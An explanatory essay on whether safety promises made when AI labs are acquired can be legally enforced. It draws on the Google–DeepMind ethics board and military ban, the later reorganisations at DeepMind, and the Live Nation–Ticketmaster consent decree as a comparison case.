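# Can safety commitments attached to AI lab acquisitions be enforced?

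## How a promise made in a takeover can become binding

When a larger company buys an AI lab, the founders selling it or a government that must approve the sale may ask the buyer for a safety commitment, which is a promise about how the lab will develop, test, release or restrict its technology after the sale. The buyer might promise to rule out military work, let outsiders test models before release, or set up an ethics board, as Google did when it bought the London lab DeepMind in 2014. Whether the promise binds the buyer depends mostly on company law, contract law and regulation. Enforcing it is difficult because, once the sale closes, the buyer owns the company to which it made the promise.

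### What changes at closing

At closing, the money and the shares change hands. From then on the buyer appoints the lab's directors, sets its budget, and can move its researchers to another division or fold the lab into a larger one. Without acting in bad faith or criticizing an ethics board, a buyer can still leave the board without staff, or shift the work the board was supposed to review to a team outside its remit.

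The lab's own directors are poorly placed to resist a new owner. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, Walsh (1988) wrote for the state's Supreme Court in *Anadarko Petroleum Corp. v. Panhandle Eastern Corp* that directors of a wholly owned subsidiary must manage it only "in the best interests of the parent and its shareholders". WilmerHale's *Delaware Court of Chancery Decision Signals Greater Protection for Business Judgment* (2006) describes a ruling in which a lower Delaware court repeated the point for solvent subsidiaries. So a director who wanted to hold back a profitable model for the sake of the lab's old mission would have to argue that the delay was good for the parent. Other countries' rules differ in detail, but an owner's power to replace the directors is not unique to Delaware.

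Some labs write their mission into their charter by becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. This protects the mission less than it sounds, because under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions, directors owe no duty to the members of the public who are supposed to benefit. Only stockholders with at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less, can sue over the balance. After a buyer acquires the whole company, only the buyer can sue, and it would be suing directors it appointed.

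### The forms a commitment can take

| Form | What it is | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | A statement by the buyer to the press, the staff or the public | Usually nobody |
| Term in the sale contract | A clause agreed between buyer and seller | The parties, and anyone the contract names as a beneficiary |
| Consent decree or other regulatory commitment | A settlement with a competition authority; a US consent decree is one that a court enters as an order | The authority |
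| Mitigation agreement | A contract in which a buyer accepts security conditions so that a government will allow the deal | The government |
| Condition set by an attorney general | A term that a US state's chief legal officer demands before a charity gives up assets or control | The attorney general |

A public pledge is the easiest kind of promise to make. In *How Twitter Pushed Stakeholders under the Bus*, Bebchuk, Kastiel and Toniolo (2023) studied one large takeover and concluded that the evidence fits the view that corporate mission statements are "mostly for show". When a publisher's chief executive offered to keep two merging publishing houses bidding against each other, the court called it an "unenforceable promise" that "can be broken at will". Andrew Ferguson, speaking as chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US competition authorities, quotes these words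 in *Eleventh-Hour Antitrust Remedy Proposals and Litigating the Fix* (2026).

In Britain, a bidder can choose whether to make a takeover promise binding. The Takeover Panel's *Post-Offer Undertakings and Intention Statements* (2014) set out two kinds of statement. A bidder making an "intention statement" need only hold the intention at the time, on reasonable grounds. A "post-offer undertaking" binds the bidder for a stated period, subject to any exceptions written into it. A bidder that gives an undertaking must also send the Panel regular written reports, and the Panel can require an independent supervisor and ask a court to enforce the promise. But the Panel mainly regulates bids for public companies, so a privately held lab would usually fall outside its rules.

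Founders can write a safety promise into the sale contract, which has legal force, but standard drafting denies nearly everyone who might enforce the promise standing, the legal right to sue over it. Reder and Haider (2020), in *Chancery Court Refuses to Dismiss Action to Enforce Post-Merger Covenant*, explain how this works when the target is a listed US company. The parties to the contract are the target, the buyer and a shell company that disappears in the merger. The shareholders, who are the real sellers, do not sign. A "no survival" clause ends most promises at closing, and a "no third-party beneficiaries" clause denies rights to anyone who is not a party. That leaves the target, which could in theory sue its new parent but has no reason to.

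Petrucci and Subramanian (2024), in *Stakeholder Amnesia in M&A Deals*, found that merger agreements typically protect employees' pay and benefits for a limited time but deny employees any right to enforce that protection. According to *Contractual Remedies in Mergers* (2026), the target's shareholders also generally cannot sue a buyer that wrongly abandons the deal before closing, even though they lose the premium.

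Courts do not always read these clauses literally. In a 2019 decision that Reder and Haider discuss, a Delaware judge let the founding family of a cable company sue a buyer that had promised to maintain a news channel's staff and budget, even though the contract contained both clauses. The judge thought it arguably absurd that nobody could enforce a detailed, heavily negotiated promise. But the decision only allowed the suit to continue, and the family could afford to sue because it had received more than $2.2 billion from the sale. Reder and Haider doubt that shareholders in a widely held company would have the money or the inclination to sue.

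An AI lab's founders resemble that family more than they resemble ordinary shareholders. If the lab is private, they can often sign the sale contract themselves, which gives them standing to enforce it without having to show that they are beneficiaries. Drafters can also name a beneficiary for a single clause; Petrucci and Subramanian point out that many merger agreements already do this for the lenders who finance the deal. They also suggest, more ambitiously, handing a sensitive decision irrevocably to an independent panel that chooses its own successors. English law also offers the deed poll, which one party signs alone and the people it favors can enforce without having signed it or given anything in return.

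Getting a buyer to agree is the hard part. Petrucci and Subramanian acknowledge that buyers want to be free to run what they have bought as they choose, but reply that a seller's board often has the power to refuse a deal, and that modest protections for employees cost little compared with the purchase price. That seems right for a year of job security, but much less so for a promise that could hold back the lab's most valuable product, where the seller should expect to accept a lower price in exchange for the clause.

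A commitment to a regulator avoids much of this, because the buyer does not own the regulator. In the US, the Justice Department submits its merger settlements to a court, while the FTC issues its own orders and can go to court if a company disobeys. But these commitments can cover fewer subjects. *Trump's 2nd Term Puts Merger Remedies Back On The Table* (Morrison, Kirby and Browdie, 2025) describes consent decrees as tailored remedies for preserving competition, so a promise about dangerous models fits only if someone can tie it to a competitive harm. Outsiders who benefit from a decree generally cannot enforce it, so if the agency loses interest, there is usually nobody to take its place.

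Mitigation agreements are based on national security, which is a better fit for some AI risks. In the US they come mainly from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases. British bidders have made comparable promises directly to government departments. Herbert Smith Freehills' *Bidder intention statements* explains that this lets the promises last longer than the five years the Panel typically accepts and gives the department its own right to enforce them. An attorney general's leverage comes from the power to supervise charities, so it exists only where a charity owns or controls the lab. OpenAI was such a lab, and the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that its restructuring terms include a nonprofit committee with power to halt model releases.

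### Behavioral and structural remedies

Competition lawyers divide merger conditions into two kinds. A structural remedy changes who owns or controls assets. For example, two companies that make rival design programs may be allowed to merge only if they sell one of the programs. A behavioral remedy sets rules for how the merged company acts. For example, a manufacturer that buys its rivals' supplier may have to keep the rivals' confidential data away from its own sales staff. The regulator's work on a structural remedy is largely over once the assets have a capable new owner, but it has to monitor a behavioral remedy for as long as the remedy lasts.

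This is why regulators tend to prefer structural remedies. Ferguson (2025), in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, said the FTC had grown too comfortable with behavioral remedies that were "difficult or impossible to enforce". But within a month the agency accepted a behavioral remedy in an advertising merger, as Morrison and colleagues record.

Nearly every safety commitment is behavioral, meaning that the buyer has to keep doing something, such as testing models before release, refusing military customers or funding an ethics board. Selling off part of the lab would not make the buyer run the rest more carefully. But a drafter can borrow from the structural approach by removing the buyer's sole control over certain decisions. A golden share does this by giving its holder, usually a government, a veto over named decisions while the buyer still runs the lab.

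### Five questions to ask of any commitment

1. Does the promise have legal force? Someone must be able to show a court or a regulator an obligation, as opposed to a hope. Even a signed contract may leave room for dispute: the buyer in the cable case called its own clause "aspirational".

2. Can anyone recognize a breach? That same clause incorporated a business plan with a headcount of 462 full-time-equivalent staff, which anyone with the payroll could check. Compare the commitment that Elon Musk tried to enforce against OpenAI, to develop the technology for the public benefit "when applicable". As ProMarket's *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose* (2024) observes, the board would decide when it applied. "Develop AI safely" has the same weakness. "Give a named outside tester 30 days with each model before release" does not.

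3. Will anyone see it? In competition cases, rivals and customers often notice when a company misbehaves, and they complain. A skipped safety test may leave no trace outside the building. Reporting duties and rights of access can help, as can a monitoring trustee, an independent person or firm that the merged company pays to check compliance and report to the regulator.

4. Does someone have the standing and the will to act? These can come apart. A founder may have a perfectly good claim and also a salary from the buyer, and an agency's priorities may change with an election. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the *Harvard Law Review*, recalls how Microsoft and OpenAI's own staff got Sam Altman reinstated after the nonprofit board had fired him. The board had the formal power and could not make it stick. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Restructuring of AI Startups*, accordingly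 urges policymakers to look past a startup's formal structure to how power is actually allocated.

5. Does the sanction outweigh the gain from breach? A buyer that cares only about money will break a promise when the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Suppose an early release is worth $500 million, and there is a one in five chance that someone detects the breach, sues and wins. The penalty would have to exceed $2.5 billion before keeping the promise became the cheaper choice. A court order stopping the release is different, since it removes the gain itself, but it has to arrive in time. The Takeover Panel gave this reason for wanting early warning: its powers work best before a breach, because afterwards it may struggle to get the action unwound. With AI, unwinding may be impossible. Nobody can recall a model once the developer has published its weights,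 the numbers that make it work.

A commitment needs a reasonable answer to all five questions. A huge penalty has no effect if nobody can detect the breach, and a diligent monitor achieves little if the only person entitled to sue works for the buyer.

### Why most of the evidence comes from outside AI

Few known sales of AI labs have carried safety terms. Several large recent transactions were license-and-hire deals, in which a large company licenses a startup's technology and hires its staff without buying the company. Most of the evidence therefore comes from other industries, including ticketing, newspapers, ice cream, hospitals, telecoms and steel.

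The law on takeover promises in other industries applies fairly well to AI labs. A Delaware judge would apply the same rules on standing to an AI lab as to a cable company, and a subsidiary's directors answer to the parent whatever the subsidiary makes. Failures to enforce promises in other industries are also informative, especially where conditions favored enforcement. If a regulator with a court order and a precisely worded prohibition struggles to stop a breach, a founder with a vague clause should not expect to do better.

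The failure rate of merger conditions in another industry is not a reliable guide to the odds for an AI lab. The known cases are a skewed sample, because disputes leave court records while quiet compliance and undetected breaches mostly do not. Even when a company kept its promise, it may have done so only because the promise required little sacrifice. An inspector can also count newsroom staff the same way for ten years, but may learn very little from today's safety tests about the models of two years later. Political attention could make AI commitments easier to enforce, because governments have more reason to watch an advanced AI lab than a local news channel. How much that helps depends on whether any of them has the legal power to act on what it sees.

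## Google and DeepMind: an ethics board written into the sale

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle any intellectual task a person can. When Google bought the company in January 2014, the founders made safety terms part of the deal. They had more bargaining power than most sellers will have, because another large company had courted them and Google badly wanted the technology. The sale should therefore be a favorable case for testing whether a private contract can hold an owner to a safety promise.

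The contract is not public. Apart from some on-the-record remarks, most of what outsiders know comes from two journalists. Hal Hodson wrote about the deal in 2019 for 1843, The Economist's magazine, and relied heavily on anonymous sources. Sebastian Mallaby told a longer version in *The Infinity Machine* (2026), which Colossus and The Wall Street Journal excerpted. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis at length, so his account draws on a named participant, but it is closer to the founders' view of events than to Google's.

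### What the founders asked for

Facebook had also negotiated with DeepMind, but those talks ended in 2013. Press estimates of the price Google paid ranged from $400 million to $650 million, and Mallaby gives the higher figure. Besides the money, the founders wanted a ban on military use and a board to review what Google did with the technology. Google's negotiator objected that such a board would mean losing control of what Google was buying.

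That objection was sensible. Unless a board can overrule the owner, it can only give advice that the owner is free to ignore, but giving it that power takes away part of what the owner bought.

Google nevertheless agreed to some version of both terms. Hassabis confirmed this in a 2015 interview with the journalist Steven Levy, describing the board as an independent advisory committee and the ban as covering military and intelligence purposes. Trusted Reviews' *What is Google DeepMind?* gives the ban the same scope, while Mallaby writes only of military use. The difference matters because a system that sorts intercepted messages for a civilian spy agency would break the wider ban but arguably not the narrower one. Neither version makes clear whether a defense ministry may use a general-purpose chatbot to write its memos.

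Hodson reported that DeepMind and Google had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale, and that it placed any future AGI built by DeepMind under the control of an Ethics Board. That would give the board much more power than an advisory committee. One anonymous source told Hodson that the agreement had real legal force. Another said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions.

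Hassabis's and Hodson's descriptions could both be accurate if the board only advised on ordinary research and took control only once AGI existed. Alternatively, Hodson's source may have overrated the document, or Hassabis may have been playing it down in an interview a year after joining Google. Later coverage does not help settle the question, because 9to5Google and Futurism were relaying Hodson's article.

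Futurism noted that some of Hodson's sources doubted DeepMind would ever build AGI, which helps explain why Google might have signed. That opinion was common in 2014, and a buyer that shared it could give away control of AGI while believing it was giving up little. For sellers, a promise about a distant technology is easiest to get while the buyer thinks the technology is fanciful. But the buyer's incentives to honor the promise change as the technology gets closer, and by then the seller has already handed over the company.

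### One board meeting

Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind before the sale, hosted a meeting of the ethics board at SpaceX in August 2015. According to Mallaby, the meeting failed. Four months later, Musk helped launch OpenAI, partly as a counterweight to Google.

The episode reflected badly on outside oversight because, from Google's point of view, the board had just given a seat to a future competitor. Members have to hear about a lab's plans to review its work, and the people who know enough to be useful often have plans of their own. An agreement can deal with this by barring members who have rival interests, setting terms of office and specifying who replaces a member who leaves. It is unknown whether the DeepMind agreement did any of this.

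There is no public record of this board meeting again, and both companies declined to name its members. Hodson's source spoke in 2019 as though an Ethics Board still existed, with the founders on it, so either the board survived in a reduced form or the agreement created a separate body that would become active once AGI arrived. In either case, outsiders could not tell whether the board was active. A duty to publish its membership and meeting dates would have shown them, with almost no burden on Google.

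### Project Mario

In the same month as the board meeting, Google announced that it would reorganize under a new parent company, Alphabet, with its side ventures as separate subsidiaries. DeepMind's founders saw a chance to win back some independence, and the talks that followed were called Project Mario.

According to Mallaby, the plan included a nine-seat board, with three seats each for DeepMind, Alphabet and independent members. If its own members voted together, either company would still need two of the three independents to reach a majority of five. This would transfer much more power than an advisory committee would, making it closer to a structural remedy than a behavioral one.

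The two sides got as far as term sheets, which summarize the main points of a deal, and a promise of $15 billion in funding. The plan depended on this money because, even if the lab had voting rights, its owner could limit its independence by cutting off funding. DeepMind's accounts for 2019 show a loss of about £477 million, and in the same year an Alphabet company waived £1.1 billion that the lab owed.

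Sundar Pichai, who became Google's chief executive in 2015 and Alphabet's in 2019, objected to the separation. He may have objected because he had been telling investors since 2016 that Google's future lay in AI. DeepMind had also become much more valuable since 2014, when Google's negotiator had worried about losing control of it.

The talks ended in 2021. Parmy Olson separately reported in The Wall Street Journal that May that Google had called them off, that Hassabis had told staff the month before, and that a review body made up mostly of Google executives would oversee DeepMind's AI work. Her sources were also largely anonymous, but she was working five years before Mallaby's book, and the two accounts agree on the outcome. Nobody has published the term sheets, so journalists' reports are still the only evidence for the seat numbers and the $15 billion.

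The founders probably could not have enforced the term sheets. Parties usually mark such documents as non-binding until they sign a full contract, and English courts will not enforce a bare agreement to keep negotiating. The founders also had little bargaining power. They could have refused to sell in January 2014, but by 2018 they could at most threaten to leave, and leaving would have given Google sole control of the technology they were worried about.

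### The panel that reported in public

While those talks went on, another part of DeepMind was running a less ambitious experiment. In September 2015 the lab had signed an agreement with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, to develop Streams, an app that warned doctors when a patient's kidneys were failing. Streams used no AI, but it needed patient records, and the trust gave DeepMind those of about 1.6 million people. In 2017 the UK's data protection regulator ruled that the trust had broken the law by sharing them.

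In 2016, DeepMind appointed a panel of unpaid independent reviewers for its health work, with Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament, as chair. The panel published annual reports, so it is the only DeepMind oversight body whose work outsiders can read. Mike Bracken, who had run the British government's digital service, resigned from the panel. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, criticized it, and Huppert defended it.

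In their 2018 report, the reviewers also raised the weakness in their own position by asking what would happen if Alphabet told DeepMind Health to do something it had promised not to do, or if a new chief executive took a different view of what the unit had agreed. They urged DeepMind Health to find a way to entrench its separation from Alphabet.

In November 2018 Google announced that it would take over the Streams team as part of a new health division, and the independent review panel closed. DeepMind explained that a panel set up for a British unit would not suit a global one. That reason may well have been sincere, but DeepMind did not need a good one. The reviewers were independent in that they could criticize the company in print, but they had no legal right to continue. DeepMind had created the panel by its own decision and could end it without anyone else's consent.

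Panels like this may still be useful, because reviewers who publish can warn patients, hospitals and regulators, who have powers the reviewers lack. The Royal Free, for example, could have ended its contract. An AI lab that trains general models has fewer partners with that kind of power.

### Whose technology is it now?

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its own AI lab in California. ChatGPT had appeared a few months earlier, and Google was hurrying to respond. Fortune (2023) reported complaints from Google workers that the company was compromising on misinformation and other harms to catch up.

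The merger could weaken the 2014 terms without breaching them. A promise about "DeepMind's technology" is fairly clear when DeepMind is a separate company with its own staff and code. But Gemini, Google's family of flagship models, came out of the combined lab, and it is unclear whether it counts as DeepMind's technology. It is also unclear whether a model that Brain researchers designed and former DeepMind staff tuned would count. A lawyer for Google could argue in good faith that the promise covered only the old company's inventions.

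For a while, distance kept the two sides partly separate. *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, reports that researchers kept working on separate continents after the merger, which complicated decisions and frustrated people on both sides.

The military ban shows how this matters in practice. In 2018, after staff protested over a Pentagon drone project, Google published AI principles that included a pledge not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. Usually nobody can enforce a public pledge like this. TIME reported in August 2024 that nearly 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter that May asking the company to end its contracts with military organizations. The employees did not cite a contractual right, and probably had none.

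Google deleted the weapons pledge in February 2025. Hassabis and another executive signed the post explaining the new principles. They argued that democracies should lead in developing AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. That July the Pentagon gave Google and three other AI companies similar contracts, with Google's worth up to $200 million. In December the Pentagon launched an AI service for its personnel, and the first model it offered was a version of Gemini.

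Whether any of this breaks the 2014 ban depends on wording that outsiders cannot read. If the ban covers all technology "coming out of" the lab, with no end date, supplying Gemini to the Pentagon looks like a breach. If it covers only what DeepMind owned at the time of the sale, or lapsed after some years, or allowed Google and DeepMind to change it by agreement, there may be no breach. The public record shows that Google removed the pledge openly and people argued about it, while the ban, which was supposed to be stronger, disappeared from public view without anyone having to announce it.

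### Who could have sued?

Suppose that Hodson's account is right, that the agreement is a binding contract between Google and DeepMind governed by English law, and that Google breaks it. No merger authority reviewed the 2014 purchase, so no regulator has an order to enforce, and someone would have to bring a private claim.

DeepMind is the obvious claimant because it is the other party to the contract, but a subsidiary is unlikely to sue its owner. The parties to a contract can also normally amend or cancel it by agreement, so Google could have DeepMind sign a new version instead of breaching a clause it disliked.

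The founders are better placed to enforce the document if they signed it in their own names, because Google could not then change it without them. They would still need a remedy, and damages compensate a claimant for his own loss. If Google later mishandles AGI, a founder who got the full price for his shares has lost nothing, because the loss falls on everyone else.

An English court can also order a buyer to keep such a promise. In *Beswick v Beswick*, decided in 1967, a coal merchant had sold his business to his nephew, who promised to pay the merchant's widow five pounds a week after the merchant died. The nephew stopped paying, and the House of Lords ordered him to continue, even though the merchant's estate had suffered no loss. So a seller can get a court to enforce a promise made for somebody else's benefit, at least when the promise is as simple as a weekly payment.

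An English court might refuse to order Google to "maintain an effective ethics board". In *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll Stores* (1997), the House of Lords refused to make a supermarket chain keep a loss-making branch open, even though its lease plainly required it, partly because judges would have had to keep supervising how it ran the shop. The military ban is more promising, because English courts are much readier to stop a party from doing what it promised not to do. Founders therefore have a decent reason to phrase safety terms as prohibitions wherever they can.

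The members of the Ethics Board might also have a claim. Since 1999, English law has let an outsider enforce a contract term if the contract expressly gives them that right and identifies them by name, class or description. Once the outsider has agreed to the term, the parties generally cannot cancel it without the outsider's consent, unless the contract allows that. A drafter who wanted the DeepMind board to last would have given its members this right. But on Hodson's account, the known members were the three founders, so the right would add no new claimant. Staff and members of the public almost certainly have no claim.

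Enforcement therefore depends on whether one of the founders would sue. Hassabis and Legg have spent more than a decade in senior roles at Google. Suleyman left and now runs AI at Microsoft, so he no longer has a Google salary to lose, but he would be asking a court to restrain his employer's competitor. Hassabis would also find the military ban harder to enforce, because he signed the post that explained the end of Google's weapons pledge. Injunctions are discretionary, and a court would probably be reluctant to grant one to someone who appeared to accept the conduct he now complains of.

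Another obstacle to enforcing the AGI clause is that nobody may know when it applies. Researchers disagree about what AGI is, and the answer would decide who controls one of the most valuable technologies in the world. Unless the agreement has a test and names someone to apply it, Google could keep saying that its latest model was not yet AGI. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when Hassabis gave up running the lab in August 2026, he told staff that AGI was close at hand. Hassabis negotiated the agreement, and if he is right about AGI and the agreement is still in force, its main clause will soon matter.

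### Hassabis's case for influence over boards

Hassabis no longer puts much faith in boards. According to Mallaby, he thinks that safety depends more on trust than on governance structures, and that his influence as leader of the company's AI work lets him protect safety better than an outside board could.

An executive whom the owner trusts may get more done by raising concerns privately than a formal board can by voting. An outside board knows what the lab chooses to show it, perhaps a few times a year, while the head of the lab can see a model during training and ask for another month of tests without calling a meeting. DeepMind's own board met and achieved nothing, and OpenAI's failed to keep Sam Altman out after firing him.

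Still, Hassabis came to this view after Google had refused him the alternative, and it is a comfortable one for a senior Google executive to hold. It is also hard to check, because if he had talked Pichai out of a dangerous release, the public would probably never hear of it. The events of 2026 offer a partial test.

Google was under heavy pressure in 2026. It had pledged to spend up to $205 billion on capital projects that year, according to The Straits Times, which is over 300 times what it paid for DeepMind, and its main model was months late. Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026) reports, citing one anonymous source, that Brin used a town hall in April to urge hundreds of the lab's employees to move faster. At an event in June, Brin himself said that he would "poke and prod" Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, and his team,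 and that this was sometimes disruptive.

On August 5, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would stop running the lab. He became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, focusing on AGI strategy and scientific uses of AI. Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and Gemini's development as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai. The lab has no separate chief executive. Kavukcuoglu had moved to California earlier in the year, while Hassabis stayed in London.

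Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, notes two competing explanations for why Hassabis stepped back. He may have wanted more time for science, or his position may have weakened. Nolan describes the change as formally completing a drift away from management that was already under way. The reason hardly matters for the argument about influence, because in every version someone else now makes the daily decisions about the models.

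Kavukcuoglu is a DeepMind veteran who founded its deep learning team, and there is no evidence that he cares less about safety than Hassabis, so it would be wrong to treat this change as the removal of the safety faction. Hassabis may still have influence as a chairman whom the chief executive respects, but Google has not announced that he has a veto or the right to delay a release.

Three weeks later, news broke that Google was moving DeepMind's responsibility team, about 90 people, into Global Affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) gave early September as the date. The evidence for the move is good. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) notes that Erin Woo of The Wall Street Journal reviewed the internal email announcing it. The team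 tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studies the psychological effects of chatbots on users.

Staff told managers that the move would make them less independent and give them a narrower view of what the Gemini teams were building. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes the same worries about access and the team's ability to detect threats. These are anonymous fears about the future, and nobody has shown that the team has since missed a danger or skipped a test. One could even argue that safety testers should sit outside the lab whose work they judge, just as auditors do not report to the people they audit.

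That defense contradicts what Google argued two years earlier. In *Building for our AI future*, a company note from April 2024, Pichai announced that responsible AI teams would move from Google's research division into DeepMind to be "closer to where the models are built and scaled". If that closeness was useful, distance from the models presumably has drawbacks in 2026. A division responsible for lobbying is also an odd choice if the aim is independence, because its job is to present the company favorably to governments.

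Google had made a similar change in 2022, when it moved another ethics team, RESIN, into the compliance unit of Global Affairs. The company said this would centralize governance, while some of the team worried about the effect on their work, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. RESIN had stopped the release of image generators and voice synthesis systems that people could have used to make deepfakes. But most product teams did not have to consult it, whereas every project had to pass a privacy review. Google later split the team up, as the article's title indicates.

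Nobody outside Google knows whether Hassabis supported the August transfer, opposed it or had no say. If he supported it, he still had influence, but safety staff who disagreed with him had no one else to appeal to. If he opposed it, his influence failed within a month of his leaving the chief executive's job. Neither answer proves that he was wrong to prefer influence in 2021, when he may have had plenty of it and no realistic prospect of a board. But this kind of influence depends on a person's job, which Google can change whenever it likes.

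On the day Hassabis changed roles, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, drew a different conclusion and left to co-found a public benefit corporation. He told The New York Times that working outside a public company would leave room for decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest. Alphabet is a founding investor in the new company and will supply its computing power, so Dean may yet have to negotiate safeguards with Alphabet, as DeepMind's founders did with Google in 2014.

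The nine-seat board from Project Mario might not have done much better if its three DeepMind seats had belonged to whoever led the lab. The lab's new head reports to Pichai, so Pichai would in effect have chosen those three members as well as Alphabet's own three. Alphabet would then have had six of the nine votes without breaching the agreement. To prevent that, the terms would have had to give the DeepMind seats to named people and let those people choose their own successors.

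## Live Nation and Ticketmaster: a conduct decree that was broken and extended

The terms of the DeepMind sale are secret, and probably nobody could have enforced them. When the concert promoter Live Nation merged with Ticketmaster in 2010, it made its promises in a public consent decree, which the Justice Department could ask a judge to enforce. It promised not to punish concert venues for buying their ticketing elsewhere, which is much simpler than developing AI safely. An owner's promise is rarely easier to enforce than this. Even so, the department accused Live Nation of breaking the decree over a period of seven years, persuaded a court to extend it, and then sued to split the company in two.

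### The 2010 bargain

A concert promoter hires the artist, takes the financial risk of the show and often chooses the venue. A ticketing company signs a contract with the venue, usually exclusive, and earns a fee on each ticket. In 2009 Live Nation was the largest promoter in the US, and Ticketmaster had for decades been the largest ticketing company for major venues. Once one company owned both, a venue that needed Live Nation's concerts might feel it had to use Ticketmaster as well.

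The Justice Department's complaint alleged that the merger would substantially lessen competition in ticketing for major venues (Federal Register, 2010). But the department filed a settlement at the same time, and in July 2010 a judge entered the decree for a term of ten years.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Judgment* (2010) contains two terms intended to create competitors. Ticketmaster had to sell Paciolan, a smaller ticketing business, within 60 days of closing. It also had to license its main ticketing software to AEG, a rival promoter and arena owner. AEG could take a permanent copy, including the source code, and modify it freely. In the meantime, Ticketmaster would run a ticketing service under AEG's brand for up to five years, with AEG setting the fees.

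The other main terms were rules of conduct. Live Nation could not retaliate against a venue for using or considering a rival ticketing company. It could not make, or threaten to make, its concerts conditional on a venue choosing Ticketmaster. Ticketmaster also could not refuse its services to a venue that booked other promoters' shows.

The decree also limited the use of ticketing data. Because Ticketmaster sold tickets for rival promoters, it could see how many tickets their concerts had sold, at what prices, and which promotions had worked. The decree barred it from passing this to staff whose main job was running Live Nation's venues, promotions or artist management. Senior executives who oversaw ticketing could still see the data if they needed it, but they could not use it in the daily running of the concert business, a rule that is hard to follow once someone has seen the data.

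The department could inspect documents and interview employees whenever it chose. But no outside monitor oversaw Live Nation, and the decree set no fixed penalty for violations.

### Why a threat is hard to prove

The department has estimated that a single concert can bring a venue hundreds of thousands of dollars from food, parking, merchandise and fees. Suppose an arena earns $250,000 from each Live Nation show, and a rival ticketing company offers it $400,000 a year more than Ticketmaster does. If the arena switches and loses two Live Nation shows a year as a result, it is $100,000 a year worse off. Live Nation may lose very little, because it can often move the shows to another arena in the same city.

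Suppose the arena switches and the two shows disappear. Tours often skip arenas because of routing, price or demand. Under the decree, withholding shows counted as retaliation only if Live Nation did it "for the purpose of punishing or disciplining" the venue. Pursuing a better deal with a competing venue did not count. The most obvious evidence of retaliation would be that Live Nation had stopped promoting shows in a building where it had always promoted them, but under another clause, that alone could not establish a violation or even create a presumption of one.

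This clause was reasonable. Without it, any venue that dropped Ticketmaster could have accused Live Nation of retaliation the next time the venue lost a concert, and the company might have had to keep sending shows to bad venues to avoid lawsuits. But the clause also meant the department needed evidence of motive, which in practice meant a careless email or a witness.

Most of the witnesses work for venues, and a venue that complains is reporting a supplier it will need next season. AEG (2026) adds, in a comment opposing a later settlement, that Ticketmaster shares its ticketing fees with venues under exclusive contracts, which gives them another reason to keep quiet. AEG competes with Live Nation and would gain from a breakup, so its account deserves some skepticism. But the Justice Department also withheld the names of the venues that had given it evidence, to protect them, which suggests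 that venues really were afraid to complain.

An experienced promoter may be able to threaten a venue without stating the threat. According to AEG, after a Live Nation show went to another venue, the Gwinnett Center, which used AEG's ticketing service AXS, asked Live Nation if something was wrong. Someone at Live Nation answered, "Issue? – three letters. Can you guess what they are?" The venue presumably understood that this meant AXS, but an explicit threat would have been stronger evidence.

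An AI lab's outside testers could easily end up in the venues' position, because they need the lab's permission to see its next model. So could startups that build products on its models. If a safety condition relies on these groups to report breaches, the regulator should expect very few reports. Regulators should also avoid conditions that depend on the buyer's motive. "The buyer shall complete these tests before release" is easier to enforce than "the buyer shall not skip tests for commercial reasons", which requires someone to prove why the buyer skipped them.

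### Six venues

In December 2019, months before the decree was due to expire, the department announced that it would go back to court. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Motion to Modify Final Judgment and Enter Amended Final Judgment* (2020), filed in January, alleged violations from 2012 to March 2019 and described what had happened at six venues, labeled A to F.

In 2017, Venue A asked for bids on a two-year ticketing contract. It had not asked about concerts, but the Live Nation promoter who placed shows in the region joined Ticketmaster's staff at the meeting and threatened to withhold them. When the venue leaned toward a rival that had offered better terms, the promoter said Live Nation would book shows there only if Live Nation had no other options in the market. The venue chose the rival anyway. Live Nation had expected to book three or four shows a year at the venue but booked none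 the following year.

An executive at Venue C reported that Ticketmaster's president had warned of a "nuclear" response if the venue chose a competitor. According to the executive, the president said that Live Nation "would never do a show in our building" and that he would deny saying so.

The trouble at Venue E began in early 2012, less than two years after the judge entered the decree. The president of Live Nation's arena business repeatedly threatened to divert concerts, the venue refused to use Ticketmaster, and between 2011 and 2015 the number of Live Nation shows there fell by an average of almost half. Under the decree, the fall in bookings would have been insufficient evidence without the threats.

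Live Nation denied the allegations. The department settled instead of asking the judge to hold the company in contempt, so no court tested the evidence from these venues at that stage. Live Nation accepted an outside monitor and more than five extra years of restrictions. Concessions this large suggest that the allegations had substance, though innocent companies sometimes settle to end a case.

### What the 2020 amendment changed

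The department called this the most significant enforcement action of its kind in 20 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Live Nation settles with Justice Department, avoiding skirmish over ticketing practices* (2019). Much of the new text resolved disputes over the old text. The 2010 decree had defined the "provision of live entertainment events" as the services needed to put on a concert, and Live Nation disputed that this included the concert itself. Under Live Nation's interpretation, the ban on withholding live events would not have applied to the concerts themselves. The amended definition covered both the concert and the services needed to put it on.

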